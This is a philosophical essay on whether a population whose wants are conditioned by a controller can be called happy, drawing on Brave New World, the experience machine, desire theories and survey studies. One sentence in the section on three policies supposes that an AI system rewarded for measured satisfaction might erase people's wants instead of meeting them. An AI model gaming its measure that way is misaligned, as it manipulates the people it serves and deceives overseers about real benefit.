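# Can a Controlled Population Be Called Happy? Imposed and Self-Chosen Well-Being

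## What is being asked when we ask whether a controlled population is happy?

A controlled population is a group of people whose wants someone else has deliberately shaped until they are content with what they get. The controller may be a ruler, an institution or an AI system. Asking whether such people are happy means asking at least three things: what state of mind they are in, whether their lives go well for them, and whether the controller has wronged them. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

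The best-known controlled population is that of the fictional World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Nobody there has parents. Workers at the Central London Hatchery grow embryos in bottles, and planners assign each embryo to one of five castes, from the Alphas at the top to the Epsilons, who do the simplest labour. Staff produce Epsilons by slowing the pump that feeds the bottle, which deprives the growing brain of oxygen. Embryos meant for work in the tropics pass through alternating hot and cool tunnels and receive hard X-rays in the cool ones, which gives them a horror of cold. The Director of the Hatchery tells students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny".

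The training continues after birth. Nurses let eight-month-old Deltas, the second-lowest caste, crawl towards roses and picture books, then set off sirens and run a current through the floor. After about two hundred repetitions, the children will hate both for life. One student understands why they should hate books but asks why they should hate roses. The Director explains that earlier generations of the lower castes were taught to love the countryside so that they would pay to travel there. But primroses cost nothing, so the state switched to teaching a hatred of nature and a love of country sports that need elaborate equipment. Older children are taught in their sleep by a recorded voice under the pillow. Beta children hear how glad they are to be Betas 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. The method is useless for facts (a boy who can recite a sentence about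 the length of the Nile cannot say which river in Africa is the longest), but it works for attitudes, which children can absorb without understanding them. People take soma, a drug that lifts the mood and leaves no headache, for any bad feeling that remains.

In the sixteenth chapter of *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, defends the World State to the Savage, a man who grew up outside it on a reservation in New Mexico. Mond tells him that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". The lower castes make up eight-ninths of the population, and Mond thinks they are happier than the rest. They work seven and a half undemanding hours a day, then have the drug soma, games and sex. When the state tried a four-hour day in Ireland, the result was unrest and more soma. When it settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas and nobody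 else, no one would put up with the low-grade work, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. Both experiments are fictional, and the novel reports them only through Mond, whose system they justify. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can also feel, but he thinks stability was worth giving up high art and unrestricted science.

The citizens themselves say they are happy. When hot gas from a crematorium jolts their aircraft one evening, Henry Foster tells Lenina Crowne, a fellow Hatchery worker, that whoever is being cremated was certainly happy when alive, because everybody is happy now. She repeats the words. Both of them heard that sentence 150 times a night for twelve years, so it is nearly worthless as testimony, because they would say it whether or not it was true. But this does not show that they are unhappy. Lenina laughed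 with delight at the jolt, and by most outward signs she enjoys most of her life. When Bernard Marx, a misfit Alpha, later asks whether she would like to be free to be happy in some other way, such as her own, she says she does not know what he means.

### A state of mind and a life that goes well

Part of the puzzle is verbal, because philosophers use "happiness" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes them. In the first sense, the word describes a state of mind, as "depression" does. In the second, usually called well-being or welfare, it means a life that goes well for the person who lives it, so calling someone happy is a value judgement. Keeping "happiness" for the state of mind makes it easy to describe people like Ned, an example from the same entry. Ned is happy, and then we learn that his wife and friends secretly hate him. We can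 still say that he was happy, but we stop assuming that he is doing well.

In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood warns against inferring that someone is "very well-off" because they are "very happy". The view that happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well is one of several competing theories.

Well-being is also distinct from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to mark the difference: the serenity of a Vermeer is good, but it is not good for the painting. The loss of *Othello* in Mond's bargain may make the World State worse without making any Delta worse off, since a Delta could not follow the play anyway. Whether the loss is also bad for the Deltas depends on what well-being consists in.

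A theory of well-being is meant to identify what is good for a person in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. Heathwood tells the two apart by imagining that someone gets a thing without its usual effects, such as a lottery winner who loses all the money at once in a foolish investment. The win then seems worth nothing, so it was not good in itself. Huxley's novel is something like the reverse of this test, because it describes a society that has contentment without freedom, knowledge and love, which commonly help to make people content. If the members of that society lack nothing that matters to their well-being, then freedom, knowledge and love are only means to it.

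### Four theories and their first verdicts

The standard division of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories comes from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Life satisfaction, a later addition, is mainly a theory of what happiness is, though a few philosophers also treat it as a theory of well-being.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, its most famous modern defender, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, the source of a pleasure makes no difference to its value, so an hour on soma counts for as much as an equally pleasant hour with a friend. The same is true of an hour in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that simulates whatever life its user likes. A hedonist like Bentham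 would judge most of Huxley's citizens extremely well off, though not the lonely, resentful Bernard. John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are better in quality than others, would presumably have valued the feelies less.

On the life satisfaction theory, a person is happy if she has a favourable attitude to her life as a whole. Lenina counts as happy because she endorses her life whenever the subject comes up, and the theory in its plain form sets no condition on how she came to do so. The Epsilons are harder to classify, because judging one's whole life takes some intelligence and the Hatchery deliberately left them without it. They may be cheerful from hour to hour without ever forming an attitude to their lives as a whole.

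A desire theorist holds that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The desired thing must actually happen, but the person need not feel anything as a result. Mond's boast that his people get what they want could summarize the simple version of this theory, and by that version they do very well. On other versions, well-being consists in getting what one would want if informed. Whether the Deltas do well on these versions is an open question, because it depends on what a Delta would want if she knew what books contain, and no Delta in the novel knows enough to tell us.

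According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whatever their attitude to them. The lists differ, and Heathwood reproduces a long one drafted by the philosopher William Frankena. Huxley's citizens do well on several of its entries, among them health, pleasure, peace and security, but badly on knowledge, freedom, self-expression, love and the experience of beauty. Most objective list theorists would therefore judge the citizens' lives poor, however much the citizens like them, although a list that gave enough weight to health and security could lead to a more favorable judgment.

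### What a controller can change

A controller who wants contented people can work on their circumstances, their beliefs, their wants, or their capacity to question their wants. The World State does all four, but it began with circumstances, the crudest method. In the third chapter of Huxley's novel, Mond describes an early law that compelled every citizen to consume a fixed amount each year. People refused on an enormous scale. The state machine-gunned eight hundred "Simple Lifers" at Golders Green and gassed two thousand devotees of culture at the British Museum before the Controllers concluded that force was no good. By the year 632, the state controls circumstances more gently, largely by letting people have what they want almost as soon as they want it. When asked whether he has ever had to wait, one student recalls that it took nearly four weeks before a girl would have him, and that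 he found the wait horrible.

The state in *Brave New World* also controls what people believe. It closed the museums and suppressed every book from before the year 150, and the students who listen to Mond do not know what a home was. In his 1946 foreword, Huxley argued that propagandists had achieved their greatest successes by keeping quiet about a subject rather than arguing about it. But a person with false or missing beliefs may still have wants of her own, and could act on them if she had the right information.

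Information would not help the Delta who hates roses, because he is not mistaken about roses. The controller produced his wants, so if we ask him to judge the result, he will use a standard that the controller supplied. Henry Foster recognizes this when he tells Lenina that, had she been an Epsilon, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. A controller can shape wants without bad motives, as do the planners of the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, whom Skinner meant readers to admire.

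The remaining capacity is the ability to step back and ask whether one's wants are worth having. The Hatchery damages it directly in the lower castes. For the higher castes, the state relies on a trained dislike of solitude, a timetable without idle moments, and censorship. Mond forbids publication of a brilliant biology paper, though he thinks its heretical conclusion quite possibly true, because it might shake the better minds' faith in happiness as the highest good. In the short essay *The Happy State*, Corjescu expects a daily contentment pill handed out by the government to have the same result on its own. Citizens would feel content and even free, but would lose much of their ability to criticise themselves or their society.

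Soma does not fit neatly into any one of the four kinds of control. It changes moods, but by itself it seems to leave wants unchanged. When Lenina falls in love with the Savage, despite all her training, a friend tells her to take soma. She does, but she still wants him between doses. Soma probably helps the state mainly with the last kind of control, since people take it when they might otherwise start to think.

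Value lock-in means that one set of values has become dominant and very hard to revise. The World State comes close to it, because its rulers treat every change as a threat to stability and its citizens have the same tastes at sixty as at seventeen.

### Three possible verdicts

Someone who finds the World State repellent may mean that its people are not happy. Because happiness is a state of mind, this claim needs evidence that their minds lack something, and the bad origin of their contentment is not such evidence. The Savage does speak of a "false, lying happiness", but only to Bernard, about the few weeks of popularity Bernard owed to him. The novel has better evidence elsewhere. According to the emotional state theory, being happy means being in a good emotional condition overall, with vitality and calm as well as pleasant sensations, and Mond congratulates the students on having been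 spared, as far as possible, from having emotions at all. People can also misjudge their own moods, and it is at least odd that a population so content should need so many soma holidays.

Another verdict is that the people are happy but lack well-being. They are usually compared to a contented slave who has adopted his masters' values, whose life most people would not envy. Objective list theorists can reach this verdict by pointing to what the citizens lack. L. W. Sumner reaches it by identifying well-being with authentic happiness, which must be both informed and autonomous. Happiness that soma guarantees whatever happens does not qualify.

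The remaining verdict is that the people are well off but wronged. This verdict is more about the controller's conduct than the people's condition, because benefiting people does not by itself show that the controller was entitled to treat them that way. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Mond claims about the Epsilons' contentment and still object to slowing the pump.

Mond would reject all three. When the Savage suggests that a life of easy pleasures degrades a man, Mond asks from what position the man has been degraded. The man is perfect by the World State's standard, and anyone who calls him degraded is using another standard and must explain it.

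## Is feeling happy enough for a life to go well?

Mond asks what position the contented man has fallen from, implying that he hasn't fallen at all. A hedonist would agree, because the man enjoys his soma and his games. To the hedonist, it makes no difference that planners chose those pleasures before he was born.

The argument that feeling happy is enough is simple and hard to dismiss. Take two women who are equally cheerful one afternoon at work. One came to love her job after trying several others, and the other loves it because nurses conditioned her to. Their afternoons feel exactly alike. Anyone who thinks the conditioned woman is worse off has to explain how she is harmed. She feels no lack, and her afternoon would have felt no better if she had come to love the job as the other woman did. Her history may matter morally, but it is difficult to see how it can be bad for her if it never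 affects anything she experiences.

Hedonists can also explain why programmed happiness alarms us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that circumstances still matter on theories of this kind. Winning a Nobel Prize can improve a life, but only through its effects on how the winner feels. Freedom and knowledge may be valuable in the same way. People who cannot question their rulers usually suffer for it, so we have good reason to distrust anyone who wants to manage our feelings. That distrust probably persists when a philosopher tells us to imagine a competent and kindly controller. A hedonist can also criticise the World State. The sirens and shocks in the Delta nursery are bad, and later contentment has to make up for them. People who fell in love might also feel much better than people at the feelies.

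### Nozick's machine and Griffin's despot

The standard reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined scientists who stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He tightened the story in *The Examined Life* (1989). The user now enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people. As an argument against hedonism, it runs roughly as follows:

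1. If only experience affects our well-being, a lifetime of greater pleasure in the machine would be better for us than our real lives.
2. Most people would refuse the machine, even after setting aside their duties to others and any fear that it might break down.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality is good for us in itself.
4. So experience is not the only thing that affects our well-being, and hedonism is false.

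Some philosophers have skipped the third step and argued directly from what most people value to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls that version invalid. Most people value wealth, for example, but that doesn't mean someone who doesn't is mistaken. The version above is better, but it works only if its explanation of why people refuse the machine is right. For decades few philosophers looked for another explanation. Dan Weijers, a philosopher who has run several studies of the machine, found 28 scholars who had written that it refutes hedonism or similar theories.

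James Griffin's objection, in *Well-Being* (1986), is closer to Huxley's world. Griffin would want to remain his own master even if a despot could give him better experiences than he would get by running his own life. The despot need not deceive anyone, because Griffin objects to losing control of his life.

L. W. Sumner, who is not a hedonist, doubts that cases like these prove as much as they seem to. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, counts him among the philosophers who think that irrelevant factors distort our reactions to the machine, such as a suspicion that it would not work. The despot case seems at least as open to this worry, since readers know what despots are usually like. Wanting something is also different from benefiting from it. A person may want to be her own master out of pride or principle, while accepting that she will be worse off. Griffin's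 preference shows that he values self-government, but it counts against hedonism only if he values self-government as part of what makes his life go well for him.

### How a programmed population differs

Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it may not apply to a controlled population. A woman in the machine is wrong about nearly everything. She believes she is writing a novel, but she is floating in a tank. The machine has not changed what she wants, though, so she still wants to write a real novel and is not doing so.

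Unlike people in the experience machine, a programmed population can have true beliefs about its life. A Delta in Huxley's World State correctly believes that he works in a factory. The state keeps its citizens ignorant of history, but a more confident controller could do without this. The state could open its archives and publish its conditioning schedules, and its citizens might read them with mild interest and go back to their games. Henry Foster is already close to being such a citizen, since he knows that his conditioning made him glad of his caste. These citizens would be as much in touch with reality as anyone, so they would have the good that is missing from the machine, if that good is contact with reality.

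The two cases also differ in what people give up. Nozick's customer leaves behind a life that she already has. Ben Bramble has even argued that the loss of memory might amount to her death, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the story assumes she survives. The Deltas never had another life to lose. (Adults whose wants a controller changed halfway through life would be closer to Nozick's customer in this respect.)

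Griffin's despot is a better match, but an imperfect one. Griffin considers the despot's offer as a man who already values being his own master. A thorough controller would remove that desire first, so nobody would want to refuse the offer. Anyone who thinks the informed, contented citizens are badly off therefore needs a different objection, perhaps that their wants are not really their own or that the things they want are not worth much.

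An experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven gives some idea of how much losing contact with reality matters to people. In their short version of Nozick's story, 29% chose the machine. When they replaced the machine with a pill that gives the same sort of pleasure but leaves the user's perception of the world intact, 53% chose the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pill as a separate thought experiment, because the choice is now between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation. That makes the pill useful here, since soma presents much the same choice. Some of the increase may be due to pills being more familiar than tanks. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves how well a person functions overall, but taking it would be a good choice on nearly every theory of well-being, so the answers are weak evidence about hedonism.

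### What people choose, and why

Nozick's second premise is a prediction about what people would choose, and in its simplest form it has held up. When Weijers put the original story to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the machine malfunctioning. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had told his readers to ignore.

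The main rival explanation of the refusals is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with a study of electricity customers. One group had a reliable and expensive service, and the other had a cheaper one that failed more often. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group picked the one labelled as their current service, and only 6% picked the other group's. Entering the machine means exchanging a familiar life for an unfamiliar one, so status quo bias could make people refuse even if pleasure were all that mattered to them.

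One way to test whether a love of reality explains why people refuse to enter the experience machine is to reverse the story. Felipe De Brigard told participants that they had been living in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, which almost any theory of well-being could recommend. But when real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still stayed. If people cared a great deal about reality and a fair amount about pleasure, nearly all of them should have left for Monaco. The samples were small and consisted of philosophy students, and preferring one's present life is not always irrational, since someone who stays may be thinking of her family, simulated or not. Even so, one would not expect this result if a love of reality explained the original refusals.

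De Brigard's cases make the machine the status quo, so they do not remove status quo bias. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked 82 people which life Boris should choose for his own sake, ignoring everyone else, and 54.5% chose the machine. In a sample of that size, this is too close to an even split to show a majority either way, but it is far above 16%.

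Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. People may think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still advise him to take the machine, because they think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives are equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or still thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

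There are two objections to this study. The first is that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. This may matter less than it seems to, because Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The second is that choosing reality in this version means giving up nothing, so anyone less than certain of hedonism should choose it just in case. This is a fair point about what the choice proves, but most of Rowland's participants explained that reality matters in itself, which does not sound like hedging. Together, the two versions of Boris's story suggest that many people think reality adds something to a life and that enough pleasure can make up for its absence. This view is not hedonism, but it is much more favorable to Mond than Nozick's was.

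In a large survey of philosophers, 77% said that they too would not enter the machine. Their answers may not deserve much more weight than other people's, because Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had imagined the case wrongly or ignored one of its conditions.

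Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to consider a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. This doesn't show that the rest thought such lives would go badly, since a future can seem empty, or wrong to bring about, without being bad for the people who live in it.

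### How much feeling counts

Researchers can ask people how well somebody else's life is going instead of asking them to choose a life. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, reports two experiments that did this, with ratings from 1 to 7. In the first, 1,253 people each read about a man named Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied his happiness, his success, or how much he had wanted this career. Making Richard happy instead of sad raised the average rating from 3.9 to 6.7. Making him successful raised it from 5.4 to 6.7, and giving him the career he had always wanted raised it from 5.6 to 6.5.

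The second experiment, with 1,128 people, tested happiness against the other goods. In one version, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is cheerful all day, but she always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris and is miserable. Averaged over Jenny and two similar characters, the happy lives scored 5.6 and the lives of people who had what they wanted scored 3.7. Bronsteen and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure Jenny is as happy in one version as she is successful in getting what she wants in the other. Still, the results suggest a popular view that how well a life goes depends mostly on feeling happy, and otherwise on getting what one wants and achieving something.

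Surveys have weakened Nozick's argument, which depends on what people would say. The share of people who choose the experience machine runs from just under 10% to 87%, depending on whose life is at stake, what the alternative is and which life is familiar. This variation makes it hard to treat the original refusals as a clear perception of what is good for us. But surveys cannot show that hedonism is true, because most people could be mistaken about well-being.

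Surveying programmed people raises a further difficulty: people answer according to the wants they already have. A poll in Huxley's World State would presumably find overwhelming support for it, because its citizens would answer from the wants they were conditioned to have. De Brigard's results suggest that support might be fairly high even without conditioning, since half of his participants, told that their current life was unreal, preferred it to a real life in Monaco.

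### Would people call them happy?

Someone could deny that the citizens' lives go well and still call them happy. Whether ordinary speakers would do so depends partly on what they mean by "happy". Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina (2022), in *Not More than a Feeling*, tested whether people use the word for feeling good or for being satisfied with one's life. One of their characters, John, is a physicist who spends four years failing to prove some hypotheses about space-time. He enjoys the work almost every day but is dissatisfied with his life. In a first study with 241 people, most readers called him happy. They did not call him happy when he was satisfied with his life but felt bad on most days. In a second study, with 402 people, the average rating was 5.1 for the cheerful, dissatisfied John and 3.2 for the satisfied, gloomy one. If the ordinary word works this way, Epsilons' cheerfulness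 from hour to hour may be enough for them to count as happy, even though they cannot form a view of their lives as a whole.

But there is evidence that feeling good is not enough when a life is wicked. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) reported five studies of characters who have many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones, and high satisfaction with their lives. In the first study, 593 participants, including 129 experts on happiness, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a character was happy. Characters who did things like caring for sick children averaged 6.3, and those who did things like killing them averaged 5.4. The gap was about the same among the experts, and it remained when people read both descriptions side by side.

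Two further studies suggest that people don't rate the wicked as less happy simply because they begrudge them happiness. In the second study, Phillips and colleagues showed 125 people a short lecture on either the benefits or the drawbacks of happiness. The lecture on drawbacks made people value happiness less, but it did not shrink the gap. In the third study, 201 participants rated a violent white supremacist happier (5.7) than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.2), the reverse of what one would expect if dislike were driving the ratings.

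The remaining studies tested whether readers were assuming that bad people feel worse. In one, with 203 participants, good and bad characters got almost identical ratings for "feels good", about 6.6, but the bad ones were rated lower for "is happy". A version in which 403 people chose a photograph of a face to show how the character felt gave a similar result. The fifth study, with 400 people, compared wickedness with ordinary misfortunes such as poverty or a terrible job. Once readers knew that a character felt good, misfortune hardly affected the happiness ratings, but wickedness still lowered them from 6.3 to 4.9. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral goodness is one of the ordinary criteria for being happy.

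Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, attribute this result to the choice of characters. Child abusers and poisoners are so strange that readers may doubt the descriptions and suppose that something is deeply wrong with these people underneath. Some details in the 2017 paper support this reading. In the side-by-side version of the first study, 95 of 279 people failed questions checking that they had accepted the characters' cheerful states of mind, and the main analysis excluded them. When people explained why their happiness ratings differed, about 48% of the explanations cited a difference in how the characters felt, although the descriptions gave them the same feelings. Only about 22% cited morality directly. The "feels good" ratings are evidence against this reading, since readers did seem to accept that the bad characters felt good. But I would not call that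 evidence decisive, because a person can feel good on most days and still be troubled.

Kneer and Haybron ran a study about wrongdoers whose societies approve of what they do. Each of the 283 American participants read about a good man and a bad man who were equally cheerful and slept equally well. In one pair, a plantation owner in the early 1800s keeps slaves in harsh conditions, while a doctor in the same region cures his neighbours. The other bad characters were a tribal warrior and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. About three-quarters of participants rated the two men equally happy, and about as many thought they were doing equally well, but only about a third thought they led equally good lives. On average, participants rated the bad men's lives near the middle of the scale, about one standard deviation below the good men's. Kneer and Haybron conclude that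 most people don't consider morality when judging happiness or well-being, but use "good life" as a broader term that covers both well-being and morality.

Haybron had earlier collected informal surveys over several years, which he summarised in the blog post *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*. He found some evidence that "happy" mainly describes a state of mind, whereas "happy life" comes closer to well-being. So a person who agrees that the Deltas are happy may not agree that they have happy lives.

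Both teams varied how moral their characters were but not whether somebody else had shaped what the characters wanted, so their results may not apply to the Deltas. A Delta has done nothing wicked, so whatever lowers the happiness ratings of poisoners and slave owners need not lower his. Perhaps the closest case is the plantation owner, who is at ease partly because his society taught him to see nothing wrong, though nobody designed him to be content. Most participants rated him as happy as the doctor. If most people use "happy" as Kneer and Haybron think, they should be willing to call the Deltas happy once they believe the Deltas feel good, and any objection to the conditioning would have to be about something other than their happiness.

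## If people get what they want, does it matter who made them want it?

Desire theory can explain what is missing from a life in Nozick's experience machine, where the user's wish to write a novel goes unmet. But it has trouble with a controller who changes people's wants and leaves the world as it is. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that there are two ways to make a want and the world match. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, someone can fetch her an apple or get her to want the banana. If all that counts is the match between what Ann wants and what she has, it is hard to see why fetching the apple would be better.

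### Ten wants and three policies

Suppose a woman has ten equally strong wants. She has six of the things she wants, including a sound roof and friends nearby, but lacks the other four: clean water, a school for her daughter, better-paid work and a chance to see the sea. A controller is considering three policies. Under policy A, the controller pipes in clean water and builds the school. Under policy B, the controller erases her four unmet wants instead. Under policy C, the controller replaces all ten wants with easy ones, such as wanting the sun to rise and the town clock to strike at noon. The controller also stops supplying the things she used to want, so she no longer minds that her roof leaks or that her other old wants go unmet.

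| | Share of current wants met | Met minus unmet | Original ten wants met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 2 | 6 |
| Policy A | 80% | 6 | 8 |
| Policy B | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Policy C | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The ranking depends on the scoring rule. If we go by the share of wants met, B and C tie for first and A comes last. If we subtract unmet wants from met ones, C comes first by a wide margin, and A and B tie. A comes first only if we go by her original wants, in which case C comes last.

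A and B tie under the subtraction rule because meeting an unmet want raises the score by two points, from minus one to plus one, while erasing it raises the score by one. So a controller with a fixed budget gets a higher score by erasing wants whenever erasing three costs no more than meeting one. An AI system rewarded for measured satisfaction could face the same trade-off. Creating a want and meeting it also adds a point, which is why C scores so well. The share rule has a different fault, which is that it gives a perfect score to a person whose only want is for the sun to rise.

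Counting only the woman's original wants excludes those the controller gave her, but it also excludes any she later develops herself. If she lost interest in the sea on her own and fell in love with chess, playing chess would add nothing to her well-being.

Policy C also has no natural stopping point. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine makes its users strongly want it to have died on a Tuesday. They have as much preference satisfaction as anyone could have, although nothing outside their heads has improved.

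### A drug with a guaranteed supply

The subtraction rule is a simple version of what Parfit calls a Summative theory. Such a theory assigns a positive number to each satisfied desire and a negative number to each unsatisfied one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts this kind of theory that he is about to improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire itself nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if she does not satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives her ample supplies, so she always can. The rest of her day stays the same.

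She would rather not become an addict, and afterwards she always regrets it. But these desires are fairly weak, because she objects only to being addicted to anything and to the nuisance of carrying the drug around. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her opposition counts for minus 100 over her whole life and each morning's injection for plus 5. The injections then make up for her opposition in under three weeks, and every later morning is a net gain. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes her life better.

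He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but pain is a counterexample. Someone in agony very strongly wants not to be in her present state. She would also prefer not to have that desire, because the state would not be painful if she did not dislike it. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that her agony is not bad for her.

Parfit solves this by counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict has a global desire not to be an addict. Her morning cravings are local desires, and she took them into account when she formed her view of addiction. On a Global theory, then, Parfit has made her life worse.

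This works only because Parfit left her global desire alone. A more thorough controller would add a second drug that made her glad to be an addict and unwilling to live in any other way. Zinke discusses a similar defence in connection with preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total preference satisfaction. Ann wants to be a pop star, and she also wants nobody to change that ambition, so changing it would frustrate her second preference. Zinke replies that one should simply change the second preference first. Ann might have a preference that protects itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with that same wish. A controller could not remove it without violating it, but the satisfactions that followed might easily outweigh a single violation. The World State shapes global preferences from the start by teaching Beta children to be glad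 that they are Betas.

A person's view of her whole life is also not always more her own than her passing wants. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, recounts the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She has a strong desire not to wash the dishes, and a strong desire not to have such disobedient desires. Parfit's addict has an alien craving that conflicts with her view of her life as a whole. In Friedman's example, the woman's upbringing instilled the general view, and her desire not to wash the dishes may be the better guide to what she wants.

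Parfit also suggests asking what a person would want in each of the lives open to her. Suppose she can spend the evening reading *King Lear* or going to a party, and would not regret either choice. If she would be very glad to have stayed in and only mildly glad to have gone out, staying in gives her the better evening. This test is sensible for choosing between evenings, but it favors a controller. A Delta who had grown up free might be mildly glad of it, with the usual doubts, while the conditioned Delta is wholeheartedly glad to be what he is. If the strength of their gladness decides which life is better, the controller can make the conditioned life count as better by strengthening the conditioning.

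More information may not help either. Parfit mentions a man, imagined by John Rawls, who knows he could do useful and important mathematics but still prefers to count the blades of grass on lawns. A Delta could likewise learn exactly what books contain and go on hating them.

Heathwood argues in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that the drug case proves less than it seems to. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while she is having it. The addict strongly wants her injection and still wants it while she knows she is getting it, so it is hard to see how it could give her no pleasure. The word "addiction" is also misleading, because psychologists use it for habits that cause distress or serious trouble, and this one causes neither. Parfit then looks rather like a friend who introduces her to a harmless food that she comes to crave every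 day and can always have. She would still rather not have the craving. Heathwood compares her to someone whose severe religious upbringing left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she is better off having the pleasures and putting up with the aversion.

This is a persuasive criticism of the drug case, but it makes policy C look better. If giving someone a new want and the means to satisfy it benefits them, then the controller benefits the woman in the town, as long as her new satisfactions outweigh the ones she has lost.

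### The fox and the grapes

People also lower their own demands without a controller's help. The modern dispute about this began with Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by individual wants should think the fox loses nothing by being denied the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster asks how the fox's preferences could then justify denying him the grapes. He calls preferences shaped this way adaptive.

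The philosopher Richard Holton, in a preface to the 2016 edition, finds two objections to utilitarianism here. One is that wants that adapt without limit give no guidance, because people will be satisfied whatever we do. The other is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Holton also notices that the fable is slightly off the point, because a fox who thinks ripe grapes are sour has made a factual mistake. A fox who just stopped wanting grapes, or formed a desire not to eat them, would have what he wanted without being wrong about anything, which makes him much closer to a Delta.

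Elster thinks a person can fit her wants to her circumstances and still be autonomous if she does so deliberately, as a Stoic or a Buddhist may. He calls this character planning. The fox's wants, by contrast, are changed by a drive he isn't aware of. People who adapt as he does also tend to give up more than they have to, usually by disparaging what they can't have. A person who plans her character can give up only what is impossible, and she is more likely to do it by learning to appreciate what she has.

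Colburn agrees that adaptation differs from character planning but thinks Elster never explains how. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. Adaptation is unconscious, but so is the process by which people come to want food or sleep, and that process isn't suspect. Elster also suggests that in character planning a person's higher-order preferences shape her lower ones. But Friedman's obedient wife may suppress her dislike of doing the dishes in just this way, without noticing, and she is not a good example of autonomy.

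Colburn's own answer is covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. This fits the fox, who could hardly go on despising the grapes while telling himself that he despises them because he can't reach them. It fits a controlled population less well. Sleep-teaching sounds covert, but Henry Foster stays contented even though he knows that conditioning explains his contentment. If conditioning still works on people who know how it shaped them, secrecy can't be all that is wrong with it. Sumner's requirement that happiness be autonomous is another attempt to say what is missing.

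### Do deprived people want less?

Adaptation matters outside philosophy because governments and aid agencies often ask people how satisfied they are. The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, which assesses lives by what people are able to do and be. He argued that people in lasting deprivation often come to terms with it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the general worry in this literature that deprived people may report more well-being than their circumstances warrant.

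The philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes the argument further in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, where she discusses a woman who put up with her husband's abuse and did not think it violated her rights. Nussbaum concludes that a preference for putting up with abuse should not carry the same weight in social policy as a preference for protecting one's bodily integrity.

Desire theorists can accept Sen's point about measurement, because saying one is satisfied is different from getting what one wants. They will find it harder to accept that people who get what they want may still be badly off because their wants have shrunk. Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that Nussbaum's examples do not show this, because the women's preferences never shrank.

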